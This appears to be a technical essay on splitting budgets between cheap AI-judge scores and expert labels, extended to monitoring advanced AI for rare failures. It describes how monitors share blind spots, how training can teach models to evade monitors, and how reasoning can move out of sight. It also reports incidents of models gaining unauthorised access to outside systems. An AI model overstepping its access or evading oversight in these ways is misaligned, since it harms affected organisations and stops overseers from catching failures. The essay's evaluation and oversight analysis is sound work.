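Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into the scores an expert would be expected to give. Their estimate has two sources of variance, one from having a limited number of scored prompts and one from fitting the curve to a limited number of expert labels. The best ratio of expert labels to scored prompts is again a square root:

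√(price of a score / price of an expert label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

Both variances here are per item, before dividing by the number of labels or prompts.

They tested this on five systems answering about 5,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, stood in for the expert. With expert labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly. The average across all the sample sizes and expert shares they tried was 94%. The method cost $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. For a single system, it was 8.8 times cheaper. The saving grows with the number of systems because they all share one set of about 250 expert labels.

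By the formula, precision would have been best with expert labels on about 17% of the prompts, rather than 5%. At 1,000 prompts and 50 expert labels, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration, but only about 44% of the money went to expert labels. These two percentages are equal at the best split, so comparing them is a simple check on any mixed design. By the same formula, spending that budget on about 490 prompts and 83 expert labels would have cut the variance by a quarter.

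A less precise calibration can be enough to rank systems, probably because an error in the shared curve moves all their estimates in a similar direction. One of the five systems was also easy to rank last because it was deliberately unhelpful. The curve ranked that system correctly but still overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 expert labels per system to check for such errors. For the other four systems, that means 200 to 800 more labels, which could cost more than the original calibration.

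Picking the best few of many candidates is a different problem because precise scores for the weak ones waste money. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) choose each new evaluation by how much it should reduce the expected loss from a wrong selection, relative to its cost. Thumbs-up ratings are useful early for rough sorting, and pairwise comparisons are useful later for separating candidates near the cutoff.

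### Deciding item by item

The company could also send the expert the items the judge is most likely to get wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out when this is better than checking a fixed share of items at random.

Their formula for a fixed share is close to the square-root rule. In the first example, it gives a share of 7.5% of scored items for experts to check, so the budget covers 1,176 scores and 88 expert labels. Together these are as precise as 216 expert labels, slightly better than the earlier 204 because the expert-checked items now also count as scored items.

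The item-by-item method estimates the judge's expected squared error on each item. It then calls the expert with a probability proportional to the square root of that error, and always calls the expert when the error is above a threshold. Dividing each correction by the probability of the call keeps the estimate unbiased.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of easy items and 17% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so the overall error rate is still 9%. The best plan has experts check 2.5% of the easy items and about 10% of the hard ones. The same budget then gives the precision of 285 expert labels instead of 216. If the error rates were 6% and 12%, the budget would give the precision of only 222 labels. So the method is worthwhile when the judge's accuracy varies a lot between items and the company can predict which items it will get wrong.

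That prediction is often the weak point. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1. The majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts replaced the expert as the expensive rater, and a small model trained to predict those verdicts was the cheap rater. The researchers took the method's settings from comparisons between other chatbots. For a typical error of five percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone, but checking a fixed share of items at random did almost as well. Item-by-item selection had a clear advantage only when they limited the data to the items on which the cheap rater was most and least certain.

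Confident mistakes can also make the estimate unstable. If experts check 2.5% of the easy items, each error they find there counts 40 times. A company that doesn't fully trust its error predictions should therefore set a higher minimum probability of checking an item.

### Several raters at different prices

Developers can often choose between several judges, and the most expensive isn't always the best. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiPPI, a method for choosing how many items each combination of raters should score and how much weight each score gets. It uses a set of items that all the raters have scored to estimate how their scores vary together, then finds the plan that gives the lowest-variance estimate within the budget.

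A budget can be divided as a cascade, in which the cheapest judge scores thousands of items, a better judge scores hundreds to correct the first judge's scores, and experts check a smaller number to correct the second's.

In their main experiments, Cowen-Breen and colleagues started with 250 fully labelled items and varied the budget for additional AI scores. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for errors in mathematical proofs, and its verdicts after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning were treated as coming from four raters with different prices. The best plan relied mainly on the 125-word version when the budget was small and shifted to the longer versions as it grew. The longer versions' verdicts correlated more closely with the truth, but they were not generally less biased, so they still needed correcting.

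A simplified example shows why the shift happens. Suppose a company has 250 expert labels and can't get more. One judge costs 1 unit per item and has a ρ² of 0.4. Another costs 10 units and has a ρ² of 0.6.

| Budget for scores | Equivalent expert labels, cheap judge | Equivalent expert labels, expensive judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 units | 395 | 278 |
| 30,000 units | 414 | 556 |

The cheap judge soon reaches the limit set by its correlation with expert labels. The expensive judge has a higher limit but needs a larger budget to approach it. The two break even at a budget of 7,000 units.

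The shift depends on the number of expert labels being fixed. If the same budget could also buy more of them, the best proportions would stay constant, because doubling every quantity simply halves the variance. (Training budgets behave differently, as Mallen and Belrose's three regimes showed.)

A higher price doesn't guarantee a higher correlation. On the chatbot comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning correlated no better with people's choices than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro alone was never the best option. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) also notes that a small specialised judge may be more reliable than an expensive general one in some domains.

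### Running a pilot

All these formulas use correlations and variances that the company can estimate only by paying for some expert labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 labelled items to set up their method when they had no related data. For a new domain, Landesberg and Narayan suggest starting with 2,000 prompts and getting expert labels for a quarter of them.

Those numbers are too large for a small evaluation. The first example needed only 86 expert labels in total, so a pilot with 200 would cost twice the entire budget. A company could instead start with about 50, count them towards the final estimate and adjust the split as it goes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets an absolute minimum of 15 human labels. Its rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The price ratio can justify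 a different threshold, but small gains are hard to get when the company has to estimate the weight from few labels.

A pilot could run as follows:

1. Draw items at random from those the company wants to measure. Leave out any that it used to write or tune the judge's instructions.
2. Have every candidate judge score every pilot item, and have an expert label each one without seeing the scores. The judges have to overlap because the value of a second judge depends on how closely its errors match the first one's.
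3. Give some of the items, perhaps 50, to a second expert. If the experts often disagree, clearer guidelines may help more than a better judge.
4. Calculate the marginal exchange rate and its confidence interval, and compare them with the price ratio.
5. Buy the next batch of scores and labels accordingly, then repeat the calculation with all the data.

For the weighted correction, the marginal rate in step 4 is

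((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (N/n)²

Suppose the pilot finds a correlation of 0.7 and the company plans to buy ten scores per expert label. One more expert label is worth about 104 more scores. The 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 71 to 159 with 200 pilot items, and from 49 to 265 with 50. The company should buy more scores per label if the whole interval is below the price ratio, and fewer if the whole interval is above it. If the price ratio falls inside the interval, the pilot gives no clear reason to change the split.

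These intervals are approximate, particularly for yes-or-no labels. The bootstrap is safer. It redraws the pilot items at random with replacement thousands of times and repeats the whole calculation, including the correction, for each redraw. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 95% intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true value only 15–52% of the time, while intervals from a bootstrap that refitted the curve contained it close to 95% of the time.

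The split doesn't need to be exact. In the first example, if the company overestimated the variance of the judge's errors by a factor of four, it would buy 769 scores and 92 expert labels, which together would still be worth 192 expert labels instead of 204. Mistakes about the total number of labels matter more. Kim warns that overestimating ρ² in a pilot leads to too few human reviews. If a company buys the 65 reviews and 2,000 scores that Kim's formula gives for a ρ² of 0.7, but ρ² is really 0.5, it gets the precision of 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

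Fixed costs don't change the best split, but they can make a judge too expensive to use. The experts need guidelines and training either way. Writing and testing the judge's instructions is an extra cost, and so is training crowd workers if they supply the cheap signal. In the first example, the mixed plan saves the price of about 104 expert labels. If setting up the judge costs more than that, the company should use experts alone, unless it can reuse the judge in later evaluations.

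The company should choose its stopping rule before it sees any results. It could stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision, or when the next batch would cost more than the added precision is worth. If it stopped as soon as the result looked good, a lucky early sample would count as success. If the company checks after each of five batches whether the model meets a safety threshold, it can use a 99% interval each time. The chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the true value is then at most 5%, provided each has no more than a 1% chance of missing it.

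For rare faults, the rule also needs a minimum number of expert labels. When 2% of answers are dangerous, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 checks find none. The estimated variance of the expert labels would then be zero, and a rule based only on the width of a standard interval would end the evaluation at once.

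## Budgeting the oversight of advanced AI systems

The medicines assistant is fairly easy to oversee. Two in every hundred answers are dangerous, and a pharmacist can recognise them in half an hour. Developers of advanced AI agents may have to look for failures that are hundreds of times rarer, in work that takes an expert days to understand. Exchange rates measured on easier tasks may not apply to this work, because the model may be more capable than its judges, serious failures may be rare, the cheap signal may miss the same errors as the model, and the experts may be slow or mistaken.

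### When the model surpasses its judges

The factor-two limit still applies to highly capable systems, so a judge that is right no more often than the model it judges can save at most half of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their mathematics covers any source of cheap scores, including crowd workers, so replacing the judge model with people who are no more accurate doesn't avoid the limit.

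Measured savings may not last, because a given judge saves fewer expert labels as the models it evaluates improve. An exchange rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too favourable for this year's. Re-measuring the rate may also become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

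The evidence on training is more encouraging. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, larger models needed fewer expert labels, and at all three prices they tried for weak labels, it was better to shift from weak labels to expert ones as the budget grew. But their tasks resembled text the models had seen in pretraining, and their $1 expert labels stand in for labels they expect to cost orders of magnitude more. The same trends may hold for a task such as finding security holes in AI-written code, but a developer would have to measure again when to switch to expert labels.

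### When serious failures are rare

Suppose an agent fails seriously in one of every 10,000 outputs. If experts review 1,000 random outputs, they find 0.1 failures on average, and about nine times in ten they find none.

Now suppose a cheap monitor flags 1% of outputs and catches 80% of the failures. It flags 10,000 of the million outputs, and 80 of those are failures. The value of 1,000 expert reviews then depends on where the experts look:

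| Outputs reviewed | Share that are failures | Failures found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Flagged | 1 in 125 | 8 |
| Unflagged | 1 in 49,500 | 0.02 |

Experts would need to review 80,000 random outputs to find eight failures. When the monitor scores 100,000 outputs and flags 1,000, experts can find the same number by reviewing only the flagged outputs. The 100,000 scores therefore save 79,000 expert reviews, so the exchange rate for finding failures is about 1.3 scores per expert review.

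The same scores are almost useless for estimating how often the agent fails. More than 99% of the flags are false alarms, so the correlation between flags and failures is only 0.08. If the experts review 1,000 random outputs and the developer applies the weighted correction, 100,000 scores improve the estimate as much as about six extra reviews would, or about 16,000 scores per review.

The 20 failures that the monitor missed are among the 990,000 unflagged outputs. If experts review only flagged outputs, they will never see these failures, and the developer can't tell whether the monitor catches 80% of failures or 20%. A few hundred random reviews of unflagged outputs almost certainly won't find such rare failures, but they can reveal a common problem that nobody designed the monitor to notice. If the agent does something harmful in 2% of outputs and the monitor never flags it, 200 random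 reviews have a 98% chance of finding an example.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more reviews than finding a few. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, experts have to review about 30,000 random outputs and find no failures. At half an hour each, that is 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. Even an agent that fails only once in 100,000 outputs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 30,000 and so not passing the test.

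A monitor with a known catch rate would make the test much cheaper. If it catches at least 80% of failures and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, at least 0.8% of flagged outputs would be failures. Reviewing about 375 flagged outputs and finding no failures would rule out an overall rate that high. But if the monitor catches only 20% of failures, the same reviews show only that the overall rate is below 4 in 10,000. The developer has to estimate the catch rate from failures found without the monitor or from planted failures.

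Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search for rare failures. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

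Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At half an hour each, people would have needed about 2,300 working years to read the flagged transcripts.

Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A method that finds half of all incidents would find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

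### When the monitor shares the model's blind spots

A second monitor helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. If two monitors each catch 80% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss 4 out of 100. But suppose neither can recognise 10 of those 100, and each independently catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they miss about 11, and adding more monitors of this kind could never bring that below 10. A second monitor that caught only half of all failures would do slightly better if its misses were independent of the first one's, because the pair would then miss 10.

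AI systems may well share many blind spots. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers tend to make similar mistakes and that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a worse one is right.

Training can make the overlap worse. Suppose the developer penalises the model for flagged failures, and this removes 90% of the failures that the monitor can catch and none of those it misses. Of the original 100 failures, 28 remain, and the monitor misses 20 of them. Flagged failures have fallen by 90%, but total failures have fallen by only 72%, and the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 29%. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar concern about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, since it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game them.

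A monitor's catch rate can also fall because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as models do more of their thinking internally, developers may catch fewer problems by reading the models' outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

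Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect *activations*, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two are trained together, without anyone labelling what the activations mean. But a description could be good enough for reconstruction and still mislead a human reader, so experts have to test the descriptions on cases where they know what the monitored model was doing.

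According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be valuable as a second monitor if they catch failures that do not show up in the written reasoning. To find out, a developer could test them alongside a monitor that checks the written reasoning, using the same known failures, and count how many both miss.

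### When experts are slow or wrong

Evaluators of leading models have very little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to help it assess how well the model could do AI research. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The agreement was unpaid, so anyone calculating a price ratio would have to put a value on the evaluators' time.

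In ten days, one person can do 160 half-hour reviews, or ten reviews that take a day each. With the monitor from the example, a person reviewing flagged outputs would find an average of 1.3 failures in 160 reviews and 0.08 in ten. If each review takes a day, the 30,000 clean reviews would take about 120 working years.

Expert errors also matter more when failures are rare. If one in every 10,000 outputs is a failure and experts wrongly flag one in every 1,000 safe outputs, 30,000 random reviews will produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones. A second expert can quickly tell them apart. But if experts overlook half of the failures they review, they need 60,000 reviews with no failures found, instead of 30,000, to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Rechecking the alarms won't find the failures they missed.

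Measuring an exchange rate for cheap signals requires a trusted expert verdict to compare them with, and on broader questions experts may not reach a clear one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

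Asking more experts for quick opinions doesn't solve this, because a quick survey answer is a cheap signal even when an expert gives it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff about their use of Claude provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

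### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several ways of catching harmful behaviour when staff use its models internally, including automated monitoring that examines activity afterwards, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block actions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that, as of July 2026, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

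Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they gave an expert judgement of the company's evidence but did not independently test its models.

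Their doubt about detecting a higher risk matters because an assessment is informative only if a high risk would probably have changed its result. Suppose an assessment always returns "low risk" when the risk is low, but also does so 80% of the time when the risk is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 50% should lower it only to 44% after a "low risk" result.

### More coverage or more depth

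If incidents are as rare as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests, experts reading transcripts at random have practically no chance of finding one, so developers may want more cheap monitoring. Cheap monitoring is also the only way to check everything a widely used system does.

Cheap monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms disabled both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flagged ones. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through these platforms. When a system fails this way, people could easily take the lack of alerts to mean that there are no problems. A developer could guard against this by planting ten known dangerous exchanges a day. A working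 monitor with an 80% catch rate would almost certainly flag at least one, so a day without alerts would reveal the fault.

Detailed expert review is more useful once a developer has found some failures and needs to understand them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. When a fifth of runs go wrong, finding another example adds little. Anthropic instead studied one of the nine transcripts in detail, then examined the other eight.

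Understanding one failure can also prevent others. All four incidents in Anthropic's large search came from tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Correcting the misconfiguration removes the shared cause, but it doesn't change what the models do when they have internet access. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has invested in them.

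A developer with 500 hours of expert time could combine these approaches. In the rare-failure example, 700 half-hour reviews of flagged outputs would find about 5.6 failures. Another 200 reviews could cover random unflagged outputs, leaving 50 hours to investigate the failures. This plan finds 2.4 fewer failures on average than spending all 500 hours on flagged outputs, but it also checks the monitor and gives the developer some understanding of what went wrong. If the first few failures all have the same cause, the developer should move more hours to investigation. If the unflagged reviews find a failure, the monitor needs improvement.

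The square-root rule gives a different split because it is designed to estimate an average precisely. To estimate the failure rate as precisely as possible, the developer would use about five-sixths of the reviews on unflagged outputs, since they make up 99% of all outputs. But with only 1,000 reviews, the standard error would still be larger than the failure rate.

### AI help for expert reviewers

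Developers can also use AI to make each expert judgement cheaper. In a *critique*, a model points out possible flaws in an output, and the expert checks those points instead of searching the whole output. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which judges made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. The experimenters had handicapped the judges to imitate people overseeing a more capable system.

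Suppose critiques cut the time for a review from 30 minutes to 10. The 500 hours now cover 3,000 reviews instead of 1,000, and experts reviewing flagged outputs find 24 failures instead of 8. If the critiques leave out 30% of the failures and the experts check only what the critiques mention, the experts find about 17, still about twice as many as without critiques. In this example, critiques help experts find more failures as long as they make experts miss less than two-thirds of the failures in the outputs they review.

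Critiques that miss failures cause more trouble when the aim is to show that an agent is safe. If assisted experts miss 30% of failures, they need about 43,000 clean random reviews instead of 30,000. At 10 minutes each, these reviews take about 7,100 hours, which is still less than the 15,000 hours unassisted experts would need. But a developer who wrongly assumes that assisted experts miss nothing will stop at 30,000 reviews, which only shows that the failure rate is below 1.4 in 10,000.

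The developer can measure how much assisted experts miss by planting known flaws, much as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposed, and comparing experts who work with and without critiques. In another design, *sandwiching*, people without the relevant expertise use AI help to supervise a capable model, and experts then check how well they did. Varying the number of non-experts could also show how many of their AI-assisted verdicts equal one expert label.

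AI assistance looks most promising when people can easily confirm what the AI finds. For example, people can test a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, by running it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined findings of hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties for its biological weapons classifiers, and marked the goal complete in October.

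The August *Risk Report* includes Claude's own review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. Any gaps that Claude points out are useful because people can check them. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because a claim that a model is safe is harder to confirm, and a misaligned model might approve the assessment too.
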